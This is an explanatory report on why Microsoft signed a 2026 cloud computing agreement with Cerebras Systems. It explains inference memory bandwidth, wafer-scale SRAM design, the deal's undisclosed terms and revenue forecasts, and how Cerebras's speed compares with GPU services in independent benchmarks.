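# Why Microsoft added Cerebras wafer-scale systems to its AI compute supply in 2026

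## Background: how a cloud company obtains computing power for AI

In October 2026 Microsoft signed a cloud computing agreement with Cerebras Systems, a California company that makes AI processors the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras announced the agreement on 12 November with its third-quarter results but did not give a price. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) gives few details beyond the signing date and the chief executive's expectation that the agreement would start producing revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

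### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a user's text. Training sets the parameters before the model is released and occupies thousands of processors for months. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly three months on 25,000 Nvidia chips and cost $78 million. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. One answer costs a tiny fraction of a training run, but every request adds that cost again, so a company whose AI products become popular needs more and more machines to keep answering.

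Models process text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Suppose a programmer pastes a long file of code into an assistant that runs Llama 3.1 70B and asks where the bug is. The prompt is 10,000 tokens long and the answer is 500. Meta released this model in 2024, and it makes a useful example because its design is public and the arithmetic is easy, though it is old and small by the standards of late 2026. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the model uses all of them for every token.

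The first stage of inference is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations on a model with 70 billion parameters. Because all the tokens are available from the start, the processor can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of them together. Prefill time therefore depends mostly on how fast the processor can do arithmetic.

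Prefill produces the first token of the answer and a store of intermediate results called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. Every later token depends on these results, and without the cache the processor would have to work through the entire prompt again for each new token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, or a little over 3 gigabytes for the programmer's prompt.

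During decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. At each step, the processor runs the latest token through the full model using the KV cache, adds that token's results to the cache and produces the next token. Generating all 500 tokens takes about 70 trillion operations, a twentieth of what prefill needed. But the processor has to fetch all 140 gigabytes of parameters from memory at every step, which adds up to 70 terabytes over 500 steps, while prefill can in principle fetch them just once.

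So decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory each second. According to Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, whose explanation Contrary Research repeats, a machine must move the model out of memory 100 times per second to generate 100 tokens per second. For the 140-gigabyte model, that means 14 terabytes per second.

Feldman's rule is right for one user's answer, but it overstates the burden on a busy service. Operators usually decode for many users together, so one fetch of the parameters serves all of them. This makes each token much cheaper but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. A user watching the text appear, or a program that needs the answer before its next step, must still wait for the parameters to be fetched from memory.

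Because the two stages strain different parts of a machine, an operator can also run them on different machines. AMD (2026) announced such an arrangement with Cerebras in July, in which both companies' processors share one workflow and the Cerebras machines generate the tokens.

### Accelerators and their memory

An accelerator is a processor for AI arithmetic, which is mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor can do the same calculations, but far more slowly, because much of its silicon is used for other kinds of work. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed to draw images on screens. Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Microsoft's Maia chips and the Cerebras wafer are also accelerators.

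For text generation, these designs differ mainly in where they keep the parameters and the KV cache. Designers can choose between two main kinds of memory.

SRAM sits on the processor, in the same silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Data has almost no distance to travel, so reading it is very fast. The drawback is that SRAM takes up a lot of area, normally six transistors per bit, which leaves less room for arithmetic circuits.

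High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor. It holds far more data than memory on the processor itself because each bit needs only one transistor and one capacitor, and because the chips are stacked. But data must travel between the memory chips and the processor, and according to Contrary Research, communication between chips is more than 100 times slower than communication within one.

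Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while its largest SRAM cache holds 50 megabytes. Holding the 140-gigabyte model takes at least two H100s if it is stored in HBM, but 2,800 if it is stored in those caches. GPUs therefore keep the model in HBM and use SRAM for the part they are currently multiplying.

This arrangement has become more of a problem over time because computing power has grown faster than memory bandwidth. According to Contrary Research, computing power rose about sixfold from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to the H100, while memory bandwidth rose by a factor of only 1.7. Prefill benefits much more than decode from such an upgrade. Cerebras instead made its processor so large that its SRAM can hold a substantial part of a model.

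### Why contracts count megawatts

Companies that trade in AI capacity often state it in megawatts, meaning the electrical power available to a set of AI machines. A count of chips goes out of date with each new generation, and it is a poor way to compare makers when one Cerebras wafer has more than fifty times the area of a large GPU. All of these machines need electricity, which is often in short supply. A site's grid connection and cooling plant can take years to build, and they limit what a tenant can install there, whichever machines the tenant picks.

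Cerebras itself was short of data center capacity in the autumn of 2026. It therefore expected its cloud revenue to stay roughly level in the fourth quarter, and it did not expect more capacity before December, according to the Russian trade report *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (ServerNews, 2026).

Prices per megawatt can mislead when contracts cover different things. Baxtel, a data center information service, reported in May 2026 that Cerebras had agreed to lease 40 megawatts at a site in Columbiana, Alabama, for an initial ten years and $1.1 billion. In its results the following month, Cerebras (2026) described a contract to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts for more than $20 billion. Both work out at about $27 million per megawatt, but this is a coincidence, because the lease covers a place to put machines, while the OpenAI contract also covers the machines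 and the work of running them. If a megawatt figure for Microsoft's agreement is published, it will be of little use for judging the price without the length of the term and a description of what the agreement includes.

The number of tokens produced per megawatt depends on the machines, the model they run and how quickly each user wants an answer, so a megawatt does not measure output.

### Buying, designing and renting

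A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. It needs accelerators for its own AI products and for customers who rent computing from it. It can buy them, design its own, or rent machines that another firm runs, and Microsoft does all three.

A hyperscaler usually buys accelerators from a chipmaker and installs them in its own data centers. Microsoft did this when it turned to AMD for large clusters, as Morgan (2026) reported in July in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*. The buyer has full control of the machines and can use them for as long as they are worth the electricity they use. It also pays the chipmaker's margin, bears the loss if newer chips make the old ones uneconomic, and has to wait its turn for delivery. Wheatley reported that Feldman told analysts in November that long lead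 times for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras's hardware. Feldman has a rival product to sell, but complaints about the wait are common.

Designing its own accelerator, as Microsoft has done with Maia, lets a cloud company avoid paying a chipmaker's margin and fit the chip to its own models and data centers. Producing the first useful chip takes several years of engineering, and the company then has to make software run well on it. It also still depends on a contract manufacturer, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make the chips and on another supplier to provide the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The effort is worthwhile only if the company installs the chips in very large numbers.

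Renting means paying to use machines that another firm owns or leases and keeps running. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent from Nebius, an Amsterdam company that operates Nvidia GPUs. Hyperscalers now routinely rent from smaller cloud companies. For example, Fortune (2025) reported a $14.2 billion contract under which CoreWeave, another GPU specialist, supplies computing capacity to Meta.

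A cloud company may rent computing power from another provider partly for speed, since the provider may already have a site with power. Renting also leaves the borrowing to the provider. CoreWeave, one such provider, paid $311 million in interest in a single quarter of 2025, according to Fortune, and had another $34 billion of lease payments scheduled on contracts that would begin by 2028. The customer takes on a contract instead of debts of that kind, but it pays the provider's margin and relies on a more fragile company to open data centers on time.

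Microsoft appears to be renting computing power from Cerebras. International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026) calls the agreement a cloud computing deal, and Cerebras's cloud business sells time on machines that it operates. This is inferred from the label, though, and Cerebras also sells machines outright. It has not said who will house or run the ones that serve Microsoft.

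### Cerebras

Five former colleagues from SeaMicro, a server company that AMD bought in 2012, founded Cerebras in 2016, and one of them, Feldman, still runs it. Chipmakers normally print many processors on a round silicon wafer, twelve inches across, and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole as a single processor, called the wafer-scale engine. Earlier attempts at very large chips failed because one defect could ruin the whole chip. Cerebras builds in spare cores and wires around the bad ones, according to Contrary Research. Cerebras says the third version, the WSE-3, is 58 times larger than the largest GPU. The company sells the processor only as part of a complete computer, which Contrary Research estimates costs upwards of $1.5 million. Since August 2024 it has also sold inference as a service, run on its own machines. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought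 in $141.9 million and hardware $68.9 million, down from $96.8 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cerebras listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in May 2026 at $185 each and raised $6.4 billion, which it called the largest stock market debut of any semiconductor company. The shares had lost almost half that value when they closed at $97.75 on 12 November, shortly before Cerebras announced the Microsoft agreement.

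## What Microsoft and Cerebras have agreed

### The announcement

In its results release of 12 November, Cerebras announced a cloud deal with an unnamed "top three hyperscaler" and promised details in 2027. The three largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Amazon had already signed with Cerebras, so investors could infer that the customer was Microsoft or Google. Feldman then told CNBC that it was Microsoft.

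Feldman also reported the October signing date and forecast that revenue would start in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which is January to March because Cerebras's financial year follows the calendar. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports this forecast from the CNBC interview more cautiously, saying that revenue "could begin" in that quarter.

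Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the agreement. Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026), published the next morning, includes no comment from the company. Everything known about the deal therefore comes from Cerebras, which wanted its fallen share price to recover. That motive gives little reason to doubt that the contract exists, since a chief executive who invented one in front of investors would be committing fraud, but it is a reason to be careful with anything Cerebras has implied about the deal's importance.

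Cerebras waited a month after the signing, until its quarterly results, to disclose the contract. American securities rules give a listed company four business days to report a material contract outside its ordinary business, but they treat a sales contract as ordinary unless the company's business substantially depends on it. Cerebras therefore presumably did not think that its business depended on Microsoft as it does on OpenAI, its largest customer. The delay is only weak evidence of this, because companies have some latitude in judging which contracts are ordinary, and even a very large contract can qualify.

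### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has disclosed the price, the length of the agreement or the number of megawatts. It is also unclear whether Microsoft has committed to a minimum payment or will pay only for what it uses. A guaranteed minimum may matter more to Cerebras than the price, because lenders are much more willing to finance a data center against guaranteed payments than against a customer's likely demand.

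Cerebras has not said which machines Microsoft will get. Its current computer is the CS-3. According to ServerNews, Cerebras plans to move to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027, when it also expects to record its first revenue from Microsoft, and to start producing the CS-5 around the middle of that year. Microsoft could start with the CS-3 or the CS-4, and a multi-year agreement would probably cover more than one generation.

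The location of the machines is also unknown. More than three quarters of the capacity Cerebras plans to have by 2027 is outside the United States, with new sites in Canada, France and Norway. If Microsoft is using Cerebras's own sites, some of the machines it uses may well be abroad. American users of a European site would wait roughly an extra tenth of a second for the network, which is tolerable for most purposes but cancels part of the time a faster processor saves. Some business customers also have to keep their data in a particular country. Neither company has named a Microsoft product that will run on the machines.

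Microsoft may or may not have received a share warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Cerebras has given warrants to major customers before. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, got one for 2,696,678 shares at $100 each, or about 1 percent of the company. When Cerebras listed at $185, those shares were worth $229 million more than AWS would have had to pay for them. At the closing price of $97.75 on 12 November, they were worth slightly less than AWS would have had to pay, though a warrant still has some value until it expires.

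A warrant works like a discount that the seller pays in shares, so accountants subtract its cost from revenue over the life of the contract. Cerebras's charge for this in the third quarter of 2026 was $36.4 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., against reported revenue of $210.8 million. If the Microsoft agreement includes a warrant, any price Cerebras publishes will overstate what Microsoft is really paying.

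### Is Microsoft buying or renting?

Cerebras sells its computers and also rents out time on them, in its own cloud or a partner's, as Feldman explained on the June earnings call transcribed in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). "Cloud deal" could mean that Microsoft will pay for time on machines that Cerebras runs. It could also be a loose name for any deal with a cloud company, including one that puts the machines in Microsoft's own buildings.

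Cerebras's agreement with AWS is of the latter sort. The two companies signed a binding term sheet in March 2026 and a definitive agreement in June, under which AWS will install Cerebras machines in its own data centers and run them alongside its Trainium chips. In its August results, Cerebras said it expects the service to reach customers in the first quarter of 2027 through Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to AI models (StorageNewsletter, 2026). Feldman explained the agreement in June by saying that many businesses want to run AI where they already have data and contracts. That applies just as well to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, so it is a reason to expect a similar arrangement there.

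Oracle signed with Cerebras in October 2026, the same month as Microsoft, for a service that starts in 2027. Sacra, a research firm, classifies Cerebras's agreements with hyperscalers as distribution partnerships, in which the larger company offers Cerebras's speed to its own customers. This classification doesn't establish who owns the machines, but two signs suggest that Oracle is buying them.

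One is a remark in ServerNews's account of the November results, which puts third-quarter hardware revenue at $86 million "without" the Oracle agreement. The contract came after the quarter ended, so it could not have contributed to that figure. But there would be little reason to mention Oracle alongside hardware revenue if Oracle were only renting.

The other sign is the forecast for the fourth quarter. Cerebras prefers to report core revenue, which leaves out data center costs that it passes on to OpenAI and adds back the charge for customer warrants. Core revenue was $230.9 million in the third quarter, with about $145 million from cloud and other services and about $86 million from hardware. For the fourth quarter, Cerebras forecast $310 million to $330 million, according to EconoTimes, and expected cloud revenue to stay about level. Hardware would then have to bring in roughly $165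 million to $185 million, about twice as much as in the third quarter.

This is a reversal from June, when Cerebras's finance chief told analysts to expect hardware revenue to fall for the next few quarters because most new machines would go into Cerebras's own cloud. He added that this could change quickly if OpenAI, AWS or others decided to put machines in their own data centers. Apparently at least one customer has now done so. Oracle and AWS are obvious candidates, and AWS needs machines in place before the Bedrock service can open. Microsoft is not a candidate, because Feldman expects no revenue from it before 2027.

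So AWS is housing the machines itself, and Oracle probably is too. These precedents alone would suggest that Microsoft had made the same kind of deal.

Cerebras's wording is evidence that Microsoft is renting. The company reports hardware separately from cloud services, and investors watch the split closely, so its managers have reason to use the word "cloud" carefully in a results release. In August they described a "partnership" with AWS but used "cloud capacity agreements" for contracts with Cognition and Lovable, two AI coding companies that have no cloud business in which to host machines for others. A "cloud deal" sounds more like those contracts than like the one with AWS. OpenAI's contract also began as a rental. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported in January that Cerebras would host the machines.

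The timetable is a little more evidence for renting. AWS signed its term sheet in March 2026 and will have waited most of a year for a service to open, whereas Microsoft signed in October and its deal should produce revenue for Cerebras within three to six months. Cerebras can move fast when it runs the machines itself, and it had a model in production for OpenAI about five weeks after the two signed. But a purchase could produce revenue just as soon, because Cerebras books a machine's sale price up front. A shipment to Microsoft in March would count as first-quarter revenue even if the machine handled no requests until the summer.

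Cerebras earns more from renting out its machines than from selling them. In June it was aiming for a gross margin above 60 percent on its cloud business and expected hardware margins to fall to the low 30s. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product.) However, every machine it rents out needs data center space, which Cerebras was short of in the autumn. If it sold machines to Microsoft, Microsoft would have to provide the space. This would also fit the opening for hardware sales that Feldman saw in November.

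The evidence slightly favors renting; odds of about 60 to 40 seem right. The case rests mainly on one word in a press release, and a statement from either company could overturn it. Microsoft could also be doing both. OpenAI's contract lets it take future capacity either in Cerebras's cloud or in its own data centers, and Microsoft, which has far more data centers than OpenAI, would have had good reason to ask for the same option.

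Cerebras's accounts for early 2027 may show whether Microsoft is buying the machines or renting them, even if the companies say no more. Cerebras would report sales as hardware revenue, in lumps as it delivers the machines, while rent would build up gradually under cloud services.

### Why the backlog says nothing about the deal's size

Some early coverage suggested that the deal was small. Wheatley noted that Cerebras's backlog had grown only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion, even though the company had recently signed AWS, Oracle and Microsoft. He wrote that this increase did little to settle concerns that all of those deals were fairly small.

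Cerebras's backlog, formally called remaining performance obligations, is the value of signed contracts that it has not yet delivered or booked as revenue. The $26.1 billion figure is as of 30 September, the last day of the quarter. Microsoft signed in October, so the figure does not include its contract and can't be used to estimate the size of its order. ServerNews, citing a report by the trade publication DataCenter Dynamics, also says the total excludes both Oracle and Microsoft.

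Even for the contracts it includes, the change in backlog understates new business, because the backlog shrinks whenever Cerebras delivers on a contract. Cerebras recognized about $0.2 billion of revenue during the quarter, so it must have added about $1.3 billion of new commitments for the backlog to rise by about $1.1 billion. ServerNews reports that Cerebras expanded its agreement with OpenAI in the same quarter, which may account for much of the increase.

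The deal could be large even though the companies have not published a price. OpenAI and Cerebras also withheld the terms when they announced their contract, the largest in Cerebras's history, in January. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, put it at more than $10 billion, and by June Cerebras was describing it as worth more than $20 billion.

None of this shows that Microsoft's deal is large, and the backlog figure doesn't indicate its size. Wheatley's suspicion may still be right, since a large cloud company trying an unfamiliar kind of machine would normally start with a modest order.

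Cerebras's next backlog figure, for 31 December, should appear with its annual results in early 2027 and will include whatever Microsoft had firmly committed to pay by then. Microsoft's share may be hard to isolate, because Oracle's commitments will enter the total at the same time and further changes to OpenAI's contract could outweigh both. If Microsoft has agreed to pay only for what it uses, with no minimum, the contract may add almost nothing to the backlog, however much Microsoft ends up spending.

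### A ceiling from the 2027 forecast

Cerebras's revenue forecasts set a loose limit. In August, Cerebras (2026) forecast core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026. In November, the company raised that forecast to between $940 million and $960 million. If revenue from Microsoft starts only in 2027, none of this increase can come from Microsoft.

Reuters reports that Cerebras expects to triple its revenue in 2027. Based on its 2026 forecast, that would be between $2.82 billion and $2.88 billion from all customers, including Microsoft.

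In practice it must be a good deal smaller. Cerebras expects to earn about $950 million in 2026, before Microsoft pays anything. Unless existing customers cut their spending, that leaves $1.9 billion of the 2027 total for Microsoft and every other customer whose spending is growing. OpenAI will probably account for most of that, because Cerebras owes it more than $20 billion of computing over the next several years. AWS and Oracle are also due to start their services in 2027. Microsoft could plausibly contribute a few hundred million dollars in the first year and still fit the forecast, but it could also contribute very little.

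The difference between Cerebras's August and November forecasts for 2027 revenue is not a usable estimate of what its new contracts with Oracle and Microsoft are worth, although it signed both in between. On the August call (Webull, 2026), Cerebras expected 2027 revenue to more than double. Twice the 2026 revenue that it then forecast would be about $1.77 billion, some $1.1 billion less than the November target. But "more than double" is a minimum, and Cerebras could have used the same words if it privately expected revenue to triple. Reuters also writes that Cerebras "reiterated" its plan to triple revenue, which suggests that the target was not new in November.

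Cerebras's $2.85 billion target for 2027 is also ambitious, since it requires an average of more than $700 million a quarter, over twice what the company expects for the last quarter of 2026. If Cerebras misses the target because data centers open late, Microsoft's first-year spending could also fall short, regardless of the contract's terms.

All of this concerns a single year's revenue, which can be a small part of a contract's total value. OpenAI signed its contract in December 2025, and Cerebras was running a model for it by February. In 2026, Cerebras expects less than $1 billion of core revenue from all its customers combined, which is under a twentieth of the OpenAI contract's value. If Microsoft's agreement runs for several years and starts slowly, its first-year revenue could be a similarly small share of the total.

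## Why a wafer-sized processor generates text quickly

The main attraction of Cerebras machines is speed, whether Microsoft is buying them or renting time on them. They generate text for a single user several times faster than most GPU services do because they read the model from much faster memory. That memory also makes them expensive for large models and long prompts.

### The memory limit on decode

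Because decode rereads the model's parameters, also called weights, for every token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on its speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read per token are the weights in use plus the user's KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares measured decode times with times calculated the same way, using the bandwidth on a GPU's specification sheet.

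When a GPU serves a single user, this limit leaves most of its arithmetic circuits idle. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter, 14-gigabyte model running on Nvidia's A100. The chip can do enough arithmetic for about 10,000 tokens per second, but with one user its memory is fast enough for only about 145.

Decoding for many users in a batch uses circuits that would otherwise sit idle. Suppose a GPU reads 8 terabytes per second, the model takes up 100 gigabytes and each user has 1 gigabyte of KV cache. With one user, the GPU reads 101 gigabytes at each step, so that user gets at most 79 tokens per second. With 32 users, it reads 132 gigabytes at each step, so each user gets at most 61 tokens per second, for a total of about 1,900. Each user's speed falls by less than a quarter, while the GPU's output rises almost 25-fold. The gain tapers off as the batch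 grows because users share the model's weights, but each one adds a cache that the GPU must also read.

In *GPU rankings* from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs a continuous benchmark, Nvidia's B200 processes 44,489 tokens per second per GPU while each user receives 50 tokens per second. The test uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The total appears to include the prompts. If so, about 4,900 of the tokens processed each second are output, enough for roughly 100 users per GPU. A GPU operator can generate text faster for each user by running smaller batches, but then has fewer tokens to sell from the same machine.

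Many recent models, including gpt-oss-120b, are mixtures of experts. They contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. This reduces the bytes read per token, which makes decode faster on any machine, but the machine still has to store every block.

### How Cerebras makes the wafer

Chipmaking equipment prints a wafer one field at a time, and a field can't be larger than 858 square millimeters. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains how Cerebras gets around this limit. Its manufacturer, TSMC, prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12 by 7 grid. Wires then connect the patterns across the narrow strips where a saw would normally cut the chips apart. The finished processor is a square 21.5 centimeters on a side, and SRAM and cores each take up about half of its area.

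Cerebras allows for defects by printing 970,000 cores and using 900,000. It also makes each core very small so that a defect destroys little. Wiring around the bad cores requires a custom set of masks (the stencils for printing a chip) for each batch of wafers. These masks add significantly to the cost, but according to Xie and colleagues, nearly every wafer is usable.

Each core has its own share of the SRAM, about 49 kilobytes, and a router that connects it to its neighbors. The wafer's total memory bandwidth is the sum of what all 900,000 cores can read from their own memories at once, around 23 gigabytes per second each. A core that needs data from elsewhere has to wait for it to cross the grid. On the previous generation, the WSE-2, a message takes one clock cycle to move from one core to the next, according to *WaferLLM* (2025), a research system for running language models on Cerebras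 hardware.

The design's weak point is its slow links to other hardware. A WSE-3 can send or receive only 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbors. Cerebras can't easily add more links, because all 84 patterns must be identical for the wires between them to line up. Extra connection circuits would have to appear in every pattern, including those in the middle of the wafer, where the circuits would take up space without connecting to anything.

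The model has to fit on the wafers because reading it from external memory for every token would be too slow. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a CS-3 can use up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, enough for a model of 24 trillion parameters. But reading 100 gigabytes over a 150-gigabyte-per-second link takes two thirds of a second, so a machine that did this for every token would generate only 1.5 tokens per second.

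A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, as much as a couple of dozen GPUs. Power converters sit directly behind the wafer, and water runs through a copper plate pressed against its face. The plate can slide slightly because the silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they heat up, and the difference is large enough to crack a conventional package. The CS-3 takes in water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's large racks can use water as warm as 45°C, and the CS-3 needs nearly three times as much flow per kilowatt. If Microsoft plans to put the machines in its own data centers, any built for Nvidia racks would need larger pumps and pipes, and probably more chillers.

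### From the CS-3 to the CS-5

Cerebras (2026) lists 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the WSE-3, and the survey repeats both figures. The company's advertised computing power of 125 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) is less useful, because it assumes that seven of every eight operations involve zeros and can be skipped. Xie and colleagues put the figure without that assumption at 15.6 petaflops.

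The CS-4, which Cerebras (2026) announced in August, is a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo processors. Each is the existing WSE-3 with more power and cooling, which let Cerebras double the clock speed from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz, according to Gear Live. ServeTheHome, a hardware publication, lists the resulting bandwidth as 43.2 petabytes per second per wafer. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) is the source for the network delays and the CS-4's power draw.

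| Per wafer | CS-3 (WSE-3) | CS-4 (WSE-3 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Computing power, without skipping zeros | 15.6 petaflops | about 31 petaflops |
| Bandwidth off the wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 3 through a switch, 2 direct |
| Power | 23 to 25 kW | about 42 to 45 kW |

Cerebras planned to ship the first CS-4 machines in the third quarter of 2026 and to move to them more broadly in early 2027.

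The CS-4 holds no more data per wafer than the CS-3, and later systems will face the same limit because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking as chipmaking improves. The WSE-2 had 40 gigabytes, and moving to a newer manufacturing process added only 4. Fitting more SRAM on a future wafer would mostly require having fewer cores.

The CS-5, due in 2027, will have a new wafer. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives targets of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on gpt-oss-120b and up to 5,000 on models with trillions of parameters. For a later machine, the CS-6, Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory chips on the wafer, which would directly address the shortage of space.

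### A worked example

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 100 billion weights of one byte each, a GPU that reads 8 terabytes per second can generate at most 80 tokens per second for one user, not counting the KV cache. Eight such GPUs can split every layer between them and read their shares simultaneously, which raises the limit to 640 tokens per second.

The same weights require three WSE-3 wafers, since two hold only 88 gigabytes. Because the links between wafers are slow, Cerebras gives each wafer a group of consecutive layers instead of splitting each layer across wafers, and a token passes through the wafers in turn. Only one wafer at a time reads weights for a given token, so the bandwidth of one wafer sets the limit. Dividing 21 petabytes per second by 100 gigabytes gives 210,000 tokens per second, more than 300 times the limit for the eight GPUs.

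No service comes close to this. Testers have measured Cerebras at roughly 1,700 to 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b, a model of similar size that reads far fewer weights per token.

Arithmetic accounts for some of the shortfall. A token takes about 200 billion operations, or 13 microseconds at 15.6 petaflops, which lowers the limit to about 78,000 tokens per second. Unlike a GPU, the wafer reaches its arithmetic limit before its bandwidth limit. It can do only about 0.74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Recent GPUs can do more than 1,000, so when they generate text for one user, they spend most of the time waiting for memory.

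Each token also requires three transfers between wafers. Two take it through all three wafers, and the third returns the result to the first wafer to start the next token. At 5 microseconds each, the transfers add 15 microseconds. Arithmetic and transfers together still allow about 36,000 tokens per second.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from coordination within each wafer. A single matrix multiplication is spread over thousands of cores, which have to combine their partial results before the next operation can start. If the 900,000 cores form a roughly square grid and a message moves one core per clock cycle, crossing the wafer takes about 0.7 microseconds. A model has dozens of layers that must run in order, so the delays add up. With 80 layers and two one-microsecond pauses in each, the delay is 160 microseconds per token, which limits the machine to 6,250 tokens per second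 however fast its memory is.

Kozyrakis (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of the theoretical limits on decode. He found that pauses for coordination waste memory bandwidth unless they are kept to around one microsecond. Hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, he found, but 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. Kozyrakis works for Nvidia, a Cerebras competitor, but Cerebras's own targets fit his limits fairly well, since its target of 10,000 tokens per second for the CS-5 is for relatively small models.

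Software can shorten the distances by confining each operation to a small group of neighboring cores. But a token then uses only one group's memory at a time, so one user gets only a fraction of the 21 petabytes per second. Researchers are still studying how best to shape and place these groups. *WaferTetris* (November 2026) tests a new method on the WSE-3 with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Layout can greatly affect speed. On the WSE-2, *WaferLLM* ran orders of magnitude faster than T10, which had been set up to treat the cores as if each were directly connected to all the others.

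Cerebras also advertises a much larger advantage in memory bandwidth than in speed, with about 2,000 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU but only up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems. The CS-4 should still be close to twice as fast as the CS-3 for one user, because doubling the clock rate speeds up arithmetic and messages on the wafer as well as memory.

### Large models and long prompts

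A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs 23 wafers to hold the weights, not counting the KV cache. Four of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, could hold the same weights. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that the parts for one CS-3 and its supporting server cost about $450,000. By that estimate, the parts for 23 of them cost more than $10 million. The 23 wafers alone draw about 575 kilowatts.

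Storing a model's weights in fewer bits lets it fit on fewer wafers. Cerebras (2026) runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with weights of half a byte each. At that size, the weights would fit on 12 wafers.

Long prompts are harder to fit because every user needs a separate cache. In the worked example, the three wafers have 32 gigabytes left after storing the weights. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from popular AI coding tools and found a median prompt of roughly 96,300 tokens. At Llama 3.1 70B's rate of a third of a megabyte per token, the cache for a prompt of that length takes up about 32 gigabytes, so a single programmer would fill the remaining memory. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs would have room for about 70 such caches.

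Llama 3.1 70B is a harsh test, since newer models compress their caches heavily. Xie and colleagues think this compression could make Cerebras attractive even for models with more than a trillion parameters, given enough users. But prompts are growing too. Almost half the requests in their sample were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most Cerebras accepted on its public service in May. The sample came from coding tools, which send unusually long prompts, but coding is also what Cerebras most often advertises its speed for.

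According to their August analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to handle a context of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty wafers cost over $20 million and draw about a megawatt. A customer that wants to run such a model on Cerebras hardware therefore can't start with one or two machines, as it could with GPUs.

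Having many wafers also changes how batching works. A single user's request occupies only one of 23 wafers at a time, so an operator needs at least 23 requests in progress, each with its own cache, to keep them all busy. These requests barely slow one another down because they use wafers that would otherwise be idle. Increasing the batch size further helps less than it does on a GPU, which has a lot of unused arithmetic capacity.

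GPUs produce more for the money when the work can wait. Xie and colleagues treat 16 Nvidia GPUs as costing about as much as one wafer. Sixteen B300s can reach 216 petaflops, compared with the wafer's 15.6, though the B300 figure is at lower numerical precision. GPUs need large batches to use that capacity, so their advantage disappears when each user wants an answer as quickly as possible.

### What independent testers have measured

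Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, sends requests to AI services and times the answers. These are its main published comparisons of Cerebras with other services, in output tokens per second for one user.

| Date | Model | Prompt | Cerebras | Other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | – | 2,522 | Nvidia Blackwell 1,038 |
| April 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | – | 1,652 | Eigen AI 681, Fireworks 615 |
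| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 10,000 tokens | 981 | fastest GPU cloud about 146, median about 43 |
| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 10,000 tokens | 1,851 | Google Vertex 423, Azure 305, CoreWeave 33 |

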